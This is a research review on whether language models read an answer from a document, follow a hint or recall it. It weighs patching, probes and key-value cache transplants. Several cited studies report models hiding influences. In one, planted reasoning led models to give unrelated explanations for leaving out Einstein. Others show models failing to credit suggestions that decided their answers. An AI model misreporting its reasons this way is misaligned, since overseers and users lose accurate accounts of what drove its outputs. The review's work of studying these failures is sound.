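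How well attribution patching handles "Paris" depends on which account is right. If reading the document switches recall off completely, recall stays off when the reading changes very slightly, so the gradient should still reflect the document's full contribution. If a counterweight responds in proportion to the reading, it responds to small changes too, so the gradient would understate the document's contribution, just as disabling the reading does.

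### Sufficient, necessary and used

In *Position*, a paper on causal claims about the inside of models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often overstate patching results. Researchers find that changing some components shifts the output, on average, over a set of prompts, and then call those components *the* mechanism for the behaviour. That wording implies that the model needed those components and that no others could have produced the behaviour, but the experiment shows neither.

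In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings, and the estimate depends heavily on how they interpret verbs such as "encodes". They endorse using both denoising, to test sufficiency, and noising, to test necessity.

They class necessity as a counterfactual claim about one particular input, so testing it requires deciding what to hold fixed. That decision is the hard part when studying language models. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt as often as needed and change any internal state, which is impossible with most causes in the outside world. But deleting the document while letting the model's recall change in response is a different experiment from deleting it with recall held fixed, and the two can give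 opposite answers about whether the document was necessary.

When a model already knows an answer, even a complete set of sufficiency and necessity tests may not show whether it used the document. Suppose denoising shows that the document route alone can produce "Paris", and noising shows that the model can still answer "Paris" without that route. The model could have read the answer from the document, or it could have recalled the answer and would have used the document only if recall had failed. Only tests that keep the unused route as it was in the original run can distinguish these cases.

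The intervention may also change which route the model uses to reach its answer. In the Brown University study *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers in writing. They altered a digit in one step, for example turning "511 + 30" into "611 + 30", and checked whether the next sum changed to match. On average, it did so only 39.3% of the time. Even when the model only had to copy its final sum, it gave the original number about half the time. If the edit itself changed the route, these results don't show that the model often makes little use of its written steps when they are left unaltered.

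Kang and colleagues suspected that the altered digit had changed how the model read the text. They tested this on the second addition step by holding the model's *attention pattern* fixed. This pattern determines how strongly each position draws on each earlier one.

| Attention pattern | Next sum matched the altered digit |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Fixed to patterns from unaltered problems | 73.3% |
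| Fixed to patterns from altered problems | 14.7% |

With ordinary attention, the altered digit usually determined the result. The third row rules out the possibility that holding any attention pattern fixed would have had this effect. The model apparently draws on the written step in ordinary runs and shifts its attention away when the step contains an error. Inserting the altered state at a single layer was most likely to produce a matching result between layers 5 and 19. At earlier layers, the model may still have had time to adjust, and at later ones it may already have settled on the answer.

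The study covers one easy task, and most other steps showed the pattern less clearly. The result is still a reason for caution with any test that inserts false information. If a model answers "Paris" after a "Tokyo" patch, the patch itself may have made it stop using the document.

Holding attention fixed could make the "Tokyo" patch more informative. The experimenter would record the model's attention pattern on the true document, then keep that pattern while swapping in the states for "Tokyo", so that attention could not change in response to the conflict. If the log-odds moved strongly towards "Tokyo", the model was probably already carrying the document's content towards the output when the two sources agreed. Nobody seems to have run this test on an answer the model already knew. The test would also be imperfect, because other layers could still react to the false word, and the model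 might never produce a "Paris" attention pattern with "Tokyo" states by itself.

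## Can a probe tell following a hint from agreeing with it?

Activation patching changes a model's activations, which can alter how the model reaches its answer. A *probe* avoids this problem because it only reads the activations. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from them, such as whether a hint changed the answer.

To train one, they run the model on many prompts, save the activations at a chosen layer and token, and label each example. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

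score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers fitted to the labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers then test the probe on new examples.

The usual measure of success is again AUROC (or AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If an auditor flags every response that scores above some cutoff, they catch a share of the responses that the hint changed and wrongly flag a share of the others. The ROC curve plots these two shares against each other for every possible cutoff. The area under it is the probability that a random changed response scores higher than a random unchanged one.

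A probe with an AUC of 0.8 can still produce more false alarms than correct detections. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, one possible cutoff catches about 72% of changed responses and wrongly flags 28% of the rest. If the hint changed 10 responses in 100, the auditor would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 25 others.

### Probing before and after the reasoning

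Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to separate motivated responses, where the model switched to the hinted option, from aligned ones, where it would have chosen that option anyway. They used three open models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) and four multiple-choice sets: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science), AQuA (algebra) and CommonsenseQA. For each question, they wrote one prompt hinting at each option, correct or not. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a metadata tag marking that option as correct. The earlier reply changed the most answers and the metadata tag the fewest.

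They wanted to know what a probe could detect when the reasoning did not mention the hint, so for the expert and metadata hints they removed every response whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". If these models mention contradicting hints far more often than confirming ones, as Cornish and Rogers found with R1, this filter removes many motivated responses and few aligned ones. The motivated responses that remain may then be unusual.

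Their probe is a Recursive Feature Machine, which Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) had used in *Aggregate and conquer* to detect false and harmful text. It scores a new state by comparing it with the training examples, giving the closest ones the most weight. At first, every direction in activation space counts equally towards distance. After fitting the scores, the method finds which directions affect them most, gives those more weight in the distance, and fits again. After ten rounds, two states count as close if they agree on the features that predict the label, even if they differ in most other ways. Unlike a linear probe, this method can learn curved boundaries. It generally did better than a linear probe here, although linear probes did better on Llama after the reasoning.

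For comparison, Mirtaheri and Belkin gave GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, the hinted prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. They asked it whether the model being tested would probably have answered differently without the hint.

| When the probe reads the state | What it separates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | Motivated from aligned | About as good as GPT-5-nano with the full reasoning |
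| Before the reasoning | Motivated from aligned and resistant | AUC of 65% to 82% |
| After the reasoning | Motivated from aligned | Well above GPT-5-nano for Qwen and Gemma, slightly above it for Llama |

The early probe runs before the model has written anything, so it can only be detecting how the model processed the prompt. An auditor could use it to flag a run before the model starts writing a rationalisation.

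The comparison with GPT-5-nano favours the probes, though. They learned from thousands of labelled examples, while GPT-5-nano had only instructions. The filter also removed most of the responses that mention the hint, which are the easiest for a reader to judge.

A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer baseline. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* includes one in a similar experiment, where every response ended on the right answer. In some responses the model had silently switched to a hinted answer, and in the others it had found the answer without a hint. Probes separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.75 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B. A classifier trained on the text reached 0.61 and 0.75, and a probe given only the question reached 0.65 and 0.66. The activations added some information, but much of the signal was available without them.

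### Recovering the hinted option

Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the hint favoured. At the end of the reasoning, accuracy was above 86% in every setting for Qwen and Gemma, where chance is 20% or 25%. It was lower for Llama but still well above chance. Accuracy was high even for responses that rejected the hint.

For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, they tracked the probe's accuracy through the reasoning. At layer 20, it began at 0.99, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. They suggest the model re-engages with the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

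The dip does not show that the hint stopped mattering halfway through. The probe reads the state at a single token, while the model can look back at the prompt at any point. A state can also affect the output when a probe recovers little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. Patching certain middle-layer states changed the predicted count, even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count easily, but patching those states had no effect.

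The late rise is ambiguous for a different reason. Just before the answer, the model's state has to encode the option it is about to write, which is often the hinted one. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B synthetic puzzles and probed its state just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while another identified the model's final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the name the model is about to write.

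This can't fully explain the rise in Qwen, because recovery was still accurate when a model rejected the hint and was about to write a different option. Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern with the same model and question set, Qwen3-8B on MMLU, although they used a different kind of probe. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option mentioned. Another possibility is that the model attends to the prompt again when it is about to answer and retrieves the hint, whether or not it relies on it.

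### What the aligned label records

Motivated and aligned responses both end on the hinted option, so their labels differ only in what the model answered in one greedy run without the hint. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict that unhinted answer. A perfect probe would spare an auditor the second run, but like the paired-prompt test, it would miss the hint's influence on a model that would have given the same answer without it.

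A probe may be able to tell answers that switched to match a hint from answers that already agreed with it without detecting the hint's effect. If the model is accurate, most of the aligned answers are right, while most of the switched ones are wrong. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly without hints, and is then tested on each question with a hint toward each option. If a third of the 300 hints that contradict its original answers change them to the hinted option, regardless of which option that is, about 7 of the 100 switched answers would be right, compared with 80 of the 100 aligned ones. A detector that used only whether the final answer was right would have an AUC of 0.87.

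A probe that detected reliance on the hint could score worse. Suppose the model copied the hint in all 100 motivated responses and in 40 of the 100 aligned ones. A probe that flagged exactly the copied answers would have an AUC of only 0.8, because those 40 detections would count as errors under the labels. The reported AUCs therefore can't show that aligned responses were free of influence, or whether the probe could detect such influence.

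*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* comes closest to testing this directly. Human annotators had marked some correct answers as having reasoning written to fit the conclusion. Probes trained on cases where Llama switched answers when given a hint did not pick out the marked answers significantly better than chance, with an average AUC of 0.56. There were only 26 of these, so the test could have missed a modest ability to detect them. Mirtaheri and Belkin note that models may process hints towards the correct answer differently from misleading ones.

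The labels are also unstable. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, which sampled its responses, Llama solved 59% of the questions behind its "switched" answers when given one more try without the hint. When the researchers kept only the questions it failed on two further tries, the probe's AUC rose to 0.82. Cleaner labels would explain the rise, but those questions were presumably also harder, which could make them easier for the probe to identify. Mirtaheri and Belkin's greedy labels are repeatable, but they don't show when two answers were nearly tied.

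### A finer label

*Thought Branches* applies resampling to switched answers, and the same method could replace the yes-or-no label with a measure of influence. For each question, an experimenter would sample many full responses with the hint and many with a neutral sentence in its place. The label would record how far the hint moved the log-odds of the hinted option and how much it changed the reasoning, such as how often the model rechecks its work or when it commits to an answer. Aligned questions would then range from those the hint barely affected to those where it changed a great deal but left the answer the same.

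A label that describes all the sampled responses to a prompt suits a probe applied before the reasoning starts, because the model's state at that point depends only on the prompt and is the same for every response. A label taken from one response adds random variation. After the reasoning, each response has its own state and needs its own label. One way to produce that label is to copy the opening of the response into a prompt without the hint and measure how well the model's answer then resists a challenge.

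When the model is already confident, the answer's log-odds will be hard to estimate, so the labels would have to rely mostly on measures of the reasoning. But training labels can be noisier than the result of an audit of one question, because their errors partly cancel out across questions. Collecting forty responses in each of two conditions on 2,000 questions would take 160,000 runs, a tenth of the number Guo and colleagues ran for each of their two most heavily sampled models.

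A first step that requires less resampling would use the existing probe. The experimenter would resample only the aligned questions that the probe scores as most likely to be motivated, along with some that it scores low. If the hint has a larger effect on the high-scoring questions, even among questions where the model was equally confident without the hint, the probe detects some influence that its labels don't capture. If the difference disappears once confidence is matched, the probe was probably detecting the model's uncertainty.

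### Represented, used and decisive

The probe results can seem to support more than they do because three claims are easy to run together.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Can it be true of an aligned response? |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the hint | A probe recovers the hinted option from its states | Yes |
| The model uses that representation | Changing it alters the reasoning or the answer's log-odds | Yes |
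| That use changed the answer | The model would have answered differently without it | No, apart from noise and backups |

"Backups" covers the cases of preemption and overdetermination discussed earlier, where the model used the hint but would have reached the same answer without it.

Recovering the hint from the activations supports only the claim that the model represents it, and some trace is unsurprising because the hint is in the prompt. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline, such as a probe trained on random labels. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) also warns that complex probes may infer features the network does not use. This concern applies more to the kernel-based probe than to a linear one, but even a linear probe can read information that the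 rest of the model does not use, such as what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls leftovers from earlier processing.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many simpler features, to study a probe that predicts whether the model will call a statement true or false. They ranked the features by how much weight the probe gave them, and then by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% and removing random ones flipped 1%.

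Intervening on a model's activations can strengthen a probe result. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes that predicted yes-or-no answers before any reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. They pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote. In one example, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer to fit. These pushes flipped more answers than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, although in a reasoning model neither had much effect.

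The experiment shows that the direction can affect the answer, but not how much it does in an ordinary run, because Cox and colleagues pushed along it at every token and chose the strength themselves.

For an aligned response, removing the hint's representation would be more informative than pushing along it. The experimenter would find the direction that encodes the hinted option, remove it from the states throughout the reasoning, and compare the result with removing a random direction of the same size. If only removing the hint's direction had an effect, such as bringing back rechecks or lowering the log-odds of A, the model was using the hint even if it still answered A. Finding no effect would be weaker evidence that the model wasn't using the hint, since it might also encode the hint in other directions, or other components might compensate.

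### Training on one source at a time

Another way to get labels is to ensure that only one source could have supplied the answer. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer did this with a dataset called AttriWiki. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked up to three names from each passage. They used three kinds of prompt to test whether the model could supply a name without seeing it.

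If the model succeeded on any of the three, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it failed all three, they left the name in and deleted a different one, so that a missing name would not reveal the label. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", which the model completed.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The main probe applies a linear classifier to a learned weighted average of the activations across layers. Brink and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the reply and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the two classes. Classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording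 explain part of the result but not most of it.

Without retraining, the probe also labelled 92% to 99.6% of answers correctly on SQuAD, where the model had to read the answer in a passage, and 96% to 99.6% on WebQuestions, where it had no passage. These figures are weak evidence by themselves because each set contains only one kind of case. A rule that labelled answers "context" only when the prompt included a passage would have scored 100% on both.

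ParaRel is a harder test because its prompts include a false statement that contradicts what the model learned in training. The probe's macro-F1 on ParaRel was 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe trained on such conflicts. The score varied a lot by topic, and fell to 0.37 for Mistral on facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki barely covers.

Brink and colleagues also changed the passages in SQuAD, using questions the model could already answer.

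| Examples | Model knows the answer | Answer appears in the passage | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriWiki, memory | Yes | No | Trained to say memory |
| AttriWiki, context | No | Yes | Trained to say context |
| Irrelevant passage | Yes | No | Memory in 92% of cases |
| Decoy passage | Yes | Yes, but in an unrelated statement | 72.4% accuracy |
| Both sources | Yes | Yes | Context in 87.1% of cases |

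The bottom row is the same-answer case. Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly default to the context when either source would be enough. They argue that the probe can't simply be detecting whether the model knows the fact, since the model knew all of these answers. That is right, but the probe might instead be detecting whether the passage states the answer. In training, the passage stated the answer in every context example and in no memory example.

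The decoy test is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. A probe that output "context" whenever the answer's wording appeared in the passage should have failed nearly every time. The probe was still wrong in more than a quarter of cases, unless the model had copied some of those answers from the decoys. A probe that detects whether the passage supports the answer would also pass most of these tests, but it would output "context" whenever both sources agree, whichever one the model used.

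Using only two labels causes a further problem. In AttriWiki, the model either recalls a name or reads it from the passage, and the probe gives a single score on a scale between the two. If a model does both at full strength, the training data doesn't determine where the score should fall. "Context" might then mean that the model relied on the passage alone, or that it used both sources and the reading left the clearer trace.

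Separate probes for reading and recall would allow both to score high on the same question. An experimenter could train the reading probe on passages that either contain or omit an invented fact, and the recall probe on questions asked without a passage, only some of which the model can answer. High scores on both would suggest that the model read the answer and also recalled it, but not that each contributed to the output.

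Checking that requires intervening on the cases where both sources agree. The experimenter could block the model's attention to the name in the passage, hold recall at its original values, and measure how far the answer's log-odds fall. If they fall much further in cases the probe labels "context" than in cases it labels "memory", the labels are also valid when both sources give the same answer. Brink and colleagues did not test this, so the 87.1% is a reasonable hypothesis about what these models do rather than a measurement of it.

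## Can the model itself say which source it used?

The obvious alternative to probing a model is to ask it which source it used. Afendulev and colleagues collected such reports, which were "context" after a supporting document and "knowledge" after an irrelevant one. These reports sound reasonable, but they are hard to check when the model would have given the same answer without the document. The researchers therefore studied what produces the reports rather than whether they are right.

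A model asked which source it used might check whether the document contains the answer, check whether the answer fits what it learned in training, or use some trace of the computation that produced the answer. Only the third method could show which source it had actually used.

### The stored state behind the words

For every token, each attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to calculate how much to draw on each position, then mixes in the corresponding values. It stores the keys and values in a *key–value cache* so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

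The question "What is the capital of France?" and the answer "Paris" produce different cache entries depending on whether they follow the document about France or the one about Ottawa. After the model answers, an experimenter can overwrite one set of entries with the other, which is activation patching applied to a whole stretch of dialogue. The dialogue's text stays the same, but when the model reads the source question, it draws on the results of a different computation.

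This works only if the two runs line up token by token. Afendulev and colleagues started from 155 candidate facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and painters, and wrote seven one-sentence documents of equal length for each fact. One stated the fact, two stated false versions of it, two stated facts about something else, and two were neutral remarks, for example about snow. They tested OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning switched off.

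### Exchanging the document, then the computation

The researchers first edited the document after the model had answered. A model that had read "The capital of France is Tokyo" answered "Tokyo". Before asking about the source, they deleted the document's cache entries or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document. In other trials, a model answered "Paris" from memory, and they then inserted a document that stated "Paris". None of these edits changed any of the four models' reports of their source. The models could quote the replacement documents, so they were able to read them. Rereading the document therefore can't explain the reports.

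Next, the researchers took pairs of runs in which the model answered "Paris" both times but reported different sources, and transplanted the question-and-answer cache from one run to the other. The recipient kept its own document. Every eligible report matched the donor's, in all four models and in both directions. Transplants from a run with the same kind of document changed nothing. On longer passages from Wikipedia, the reports matched the donor's in 97.2% to 100% of cases.

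Another transplant is evidence against the idea that the model checks its answer against what it knows. The researchers took runs that had answered "Tokyo" from a false document and replaced only the question's entries with those from a run with a neutral document. Three of the models then reported "knowledge" in 68% to 100% of cases, although what they knew contradicted the answer. Qwen3-32B did so in 26% of cases.

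For runs with identical answers, the question's entries alone changed 75% to 100% of reports in three of the four models, while the answer's entries alone changed at most 3%. The question's entries include those for the formatting tokens just before the answer, where the model works out the answer's first word, so they may reflect that choice too. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model forms the relevant state before it chooses an answer.

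### A direction that carries the report

Afendulev and colleagues then looked for the part of the cache that matters, using the two smaller models. At each layer, they averaged the values over the question or answer tokens and took the mean difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one:

d = mean(values with supporting document − values with irrelevant document)

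They fitted these directions before asking any source question, and tested them on kinds of fact left out of the fitting. Adding or subtracting 3d after the answer reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports, depending on the model and the kind of document. Random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. However, adding or subtracting d, which matches the average natural difference, never reversed more than 43% and often reversed none. Using 3d might create states that the model never reaches by itself.

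A second test avoided this problem by using only amounts that had occurred in real runs. The researchers fitted directions for the keys as well, then swapped only the part of each entry that lies along the fitted directions.

| Edit after the answer | Reports changed, OLMo-3-7B | Reports changed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant the whole question-and-answer cache | 100% | 100% |
| The same, but restore the recipient's original part along the fitted directions | 1.1% | 0% |
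| The same, but restore a different part that accounts for a similar share of the difference between runs | 100% | 94.7% |
| Transfer only the donor's part along the fitted directions | 97.9% | 100% |
| Transfer only the donor's part along random directions | 0% | 0% |

The fitted directions therefore account for nearly all of the transplant's effect on the report. Pushing along them while the model is still answering also affects which source it uses. When the models were told to follow a document that said "Tokyo", pushing towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's to the true one. When they were told to prefer their own knowledge, pushing towards the document switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's to the false one. Pushing along random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except when OLMo was pushed towards the document, where it switched 24%.

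None of this makes the reports accurate. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong. When an experimenter puts words into a model's reply, the model typically says, correctly, that the words are not its own. But if the experimenter also injects the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, the model may accept the words as its own.

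### Evidence available or evidence used

Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that the stored state might record that supporting evidence was *available*, that the model *used* it, or both. Their runs with a supporting document differ from those with an irrelevant one in both respects, so comparing them doesn't separate these possibilities. Steering the choice of source doesn't separate them either. A signal meaning "the document answers this question" could make the model read its answer from the document and later report "context". That signal might be just as strong when the model recalled "Paris" without using the document.

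They tried to separate having the evidence from following it by keeping the false document and changing the instruction. When told to trust the document, the model answered "Tokyo", and when warned that it might be wrong, the model answered "Paris". To remove the effect of the instruction itself, the researchers made the same change with an irrelevant document, subtracted its effect, and fitted a new direction to what remained. Pushing along this direction at the answer tokens removed 72% of OLMo's "context" reports after a false document and all of Qwen's. But the model's answer had changed along with the instruction, so the direction may partly encode the difference between "Tokyo" and "Paris". On Qwen, pushing along it also produced hardly any "context" reports where there had been none.

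The choice of runs adds to the uncertainty. The researchers kept only runs whose answer and report both matched what they expected for that kind of document. Between 92% and 100% of runs qualified in most conditions, and 81% to 82% of OLMo-3-7B's runs with an irrelevant fact. This filter makes the effect of an edit easy to see, but it removes any run in which a model had a true document and reported "knowledge". There can't have been many such runs, so the models must have reported "context" almost every time the document stated the answer. Those reports might have been correct, since the instruction told the models to use a relevant document, but a model would have produced the same reports if they depended only on whether the document was relevant.

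The experiments also used only one wording of the source question, which offered just two labels. The dialogues were shorter than 300 tokens and covered simple facts. The model's state might be less clear-cut after it reads a long document that supports part of an answer.

### An experiment to separate them

To separate availability from use, an experimenter needs runs in which the document states the right answer and the model gives it, but relies on the document to different degrees. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) suggests a way to produce such runs. Shih and colleagues kept a false claim fixed and varied how authoritative the prompt made it sound. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim in 90% of prompts when it had high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") and in 14% when it had low authority, for example when it was described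 as "an unverified rumor".

Shih and colleagues fitted directions for authority on prompts where the context and the model's memory agreed. On prompts where the two conflicted, they then swapped the values along those directions between high- and low-authority versions. This reproduced 30% to 68% of authority's effect on the choice of source, depending on the model. So the models represent authority even when it makes no difference to the answer, and they use a related representation when it does.

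The experiment proposed here would apply this to true documents:

1. Write two versions of the document about France, one saying that the capital is definitely Paris and one calling this an unverified rumour. Match their lengths, and keep the runs that answer "Paris".
2. Measure use in a copy of each run by applying the "Tokyo" patch with attention held fixed, as proposed earlier, and recording how far the answer's log-odds move.
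3. Ask for the source in the unedited runs, and record the probability of "context", not just the more likely label.
4. Transplant the question-and-answer cache between runs with high and low measured use.

If the stored state records only availability, the probability of "context" should stay about the same in every run, and the transplants should hardly change it. If the state records use, that probability should fall as measured use falls, and a transplant should move it towards the donor run's value. The word "rumour" might also push a model towards reporting "knowledge", so the most important comparison is between runs with the same wording but different measured use.

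The separate measurement in step 2 is essential because a direction that predicts which source the model reports using might play no part in choosing the answer. In another test by Shih and colleagues, on facts about states and countries, a direction fitted on one set identified high authority in the other almost perfectly, but changing it at any single layer had little effect on which source the model followed.

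### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

A model can report its source when asked. It can also disclose an influence unprompted in its reasoning, but it often doesn't, and Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever mentioned hints that agreed with it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such silence is poor evidence of unfaithfulness, because a transformer's computation runs along many paths at once and a chain of thought has to compress it into a single sequence of text. An account can therefore be accurate but *incomplete*, leaving out something that mattered. It is *unfaithful* if the reasons it gives are not the ones that produced the answer.

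In the temple-mound example, reasoning that mentions only the archaeology could be incomplete or unfaithful. If the model worked through the archaeology and also gave weight to the professor's answer, and either would have been enough for it to choose A, the reasoning is incomplete. If the model accepted the professor's answer and the archaeology had no effect, the reasoning is unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the reasoning still affected the answer in responses that had switched to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in about 60% for Llama-3.2-3B when black squares marked the hinted option. They also trained models to forget one reasoning step at a time. For the same Llama model, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer in more than half of the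 cases they could test.

Their new measure, *faithful@k*, asks how likely it is that at least one of k replies mentions the hint. If n sampled replies switched to the hinted answer and c of them mention the hint, the score for that question is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With black squares or an answer hidden in metadata, the scores of all three barely rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, since more attempts often bring out a mention.

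But the score rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint even occasionally. If 4 of 32 switched replies mention it, faithful@1 is 12.5% and faithful@16 is 95%, although 28 of the replies don't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava answer the objection that they might be picking out rare faithful replies by arguing that chance would make the scores grow in similar ways for every kind of hint. But chance would make the scores grow differently if the starting rates were far enough apart. On easy science questions, Gemma mentioned the professor in 17% of its switched answers without sampling, and the metadata in 0.4%. If each reply independently had those chances, at least one of 16 replies would mention the professor 95% of the time and the metadata 7% of the time, which is close to the pattern they found.

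The judge model that looked for mentions is another weakness. In a check against 100 hand-labelled responses, only 36% of the acknowledgments it reported were real, and it reported an acknowledgment in 11% of the responses that had none. At that rate, 16 responses with no acknowledgment would produce at least one false detection about 84% of the time. The flat scores for metadata and black squares suggest that the error is less common for some kinds of hint, but it could still inflate the professor results.

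Faithful@k can help an auditor discover that a hint is affecting a model, because sampling more replies may reveal the influence. It doesn't show whether the hint affected a particular reply that doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava make the same point about a model that reaches its answer by several routes and describes only one, which may be what happens when a hint agrees with the answer the model would have given anyway. They write that telling such cases apart would require controlled settings in which the active routes are known.

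### When someone asks directly

Compression is a weaker explanation for leaving out an influence when someone asks the model about it and the model has room to answer at length. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by planting a thought at the start of a model's reasoning. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, in which the models almost always include Einstein. The planted thought told the model to avoid Einstein and gave either a plausible reason (pseudoscientific groups have co-opted his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). They then asked the model why Einstein was missing.

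| Model | Still listed the item, plausible reason | Disclosed the plausible reason | Still listed the item, extreme reason | Disclosed the extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 35.3% | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 70.9% | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 14.2% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without a planted thought, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the thoughts clearly changed the answers. The models often gave unrelated explanations, such as a wish to cover a range of fields, instead of disclosing the thoughts. Such explanations are worse than incomplete because they replace the reason in the text with a different one.

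The rates probably overstate the concealment somewhat. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 replies, one for every run with a planted thought. If some of those replies were about lists that did contain the item, R1's disclosure rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63% among the lists that left it out. The criterion for disclosure is also strict, since a reply had to repeat the planted reason and present it as the model's own. Finally, each planted thought combined an order to leave the item out with a reason, and the model may have followed the order without being influenced by the reason. Repeating the reason would then also have been inaccurate.

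In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure without planting any reasoning. They told models to end each answer with a line naming the supplied information it relied on, or "none". They then compared this line with whether removing the information changed the answer. Nine of eleven frontier models credited a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had determined the answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of such cases and GPT-5.5 in 55%, but they also credited 65% and 23%, respectively, of the suggestions that had made no difference.

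A model can disclose an influence in its reasoning without disclosing it to the user. Zhou and colleagues trained one model to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. The model then distinguished influential suggestions from others with a balanced accuracy of 0.74 in its reasoning, but only 0.50, the level of chance, in the line the user sees. Training that line directly raised its balanced accuracy in four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

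### What would a truthful report say?

That training needs a rule for what counts as a correct report. Zhou and colleagues sample four answers without the suggestion. The model should credit the suggestion if at most one of these matches the suggested answer, and write "none" if at least three do. Zhou and colleagues state that this measures dependence and not internal reliance, so a suggestion that reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway counts as having no influence. In most same-answer cases, this rule would therefore train a model to write "none" even if it took its answer directly from the context.

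Whether that denial is true depends on how the model got its answer. In the table, the document and the model's memory would each have been enough to produce "Paris".

| How the model got "Paris" | "The document" | "Both" | "I would have said this anyway" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It read the document and recalled the answer, and each was enough | Incomplete | True | True |
| It read the document, which kept recall from contributing | True | False | True |
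| It recalled the answer and made no use of the document | False | False | True |

"Both" best describes true overdetermination, but a user may take it to mean that two independent sources support the answer, which would be true in all three rows. Afendulev and colleagues asked their models to choose between "context" and "knowledge", with no option for "both", so an answer of "context" might mean that the model used the document alone or together with its memory.

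The reply "the document" is the most useful one for someone who wants to know where an error could have come from, but it is also the hardest to verify, because checking it requires the kind of internal experiment described above.

"I would have said this anyway" is true in every row, so it can't be used to identify which source the model used. A user who suggested an answer can still learn from it whether the model would have reached that answer without the suggestion, which is what matters if the user wants a second opinion. But it can hide how much the suggestion raised the probability of the answer. If a model would give an answer 75% of the time unaided and a suggestion raises that to 99%, Zhou and colleagues' rule would still count the suggestion as having no influence about 74% of the time.

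Models are also bad at judging what they would have said. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Mentioning a person's race and gender moved GPT-4.1's log-odds of "yes" an average of 3.85 away from their value without those details. When the researchers asked it to answer as if it didn't know the details, the gap grew to 9.24. Qwen's gap grew from 1.34 to 5.46.

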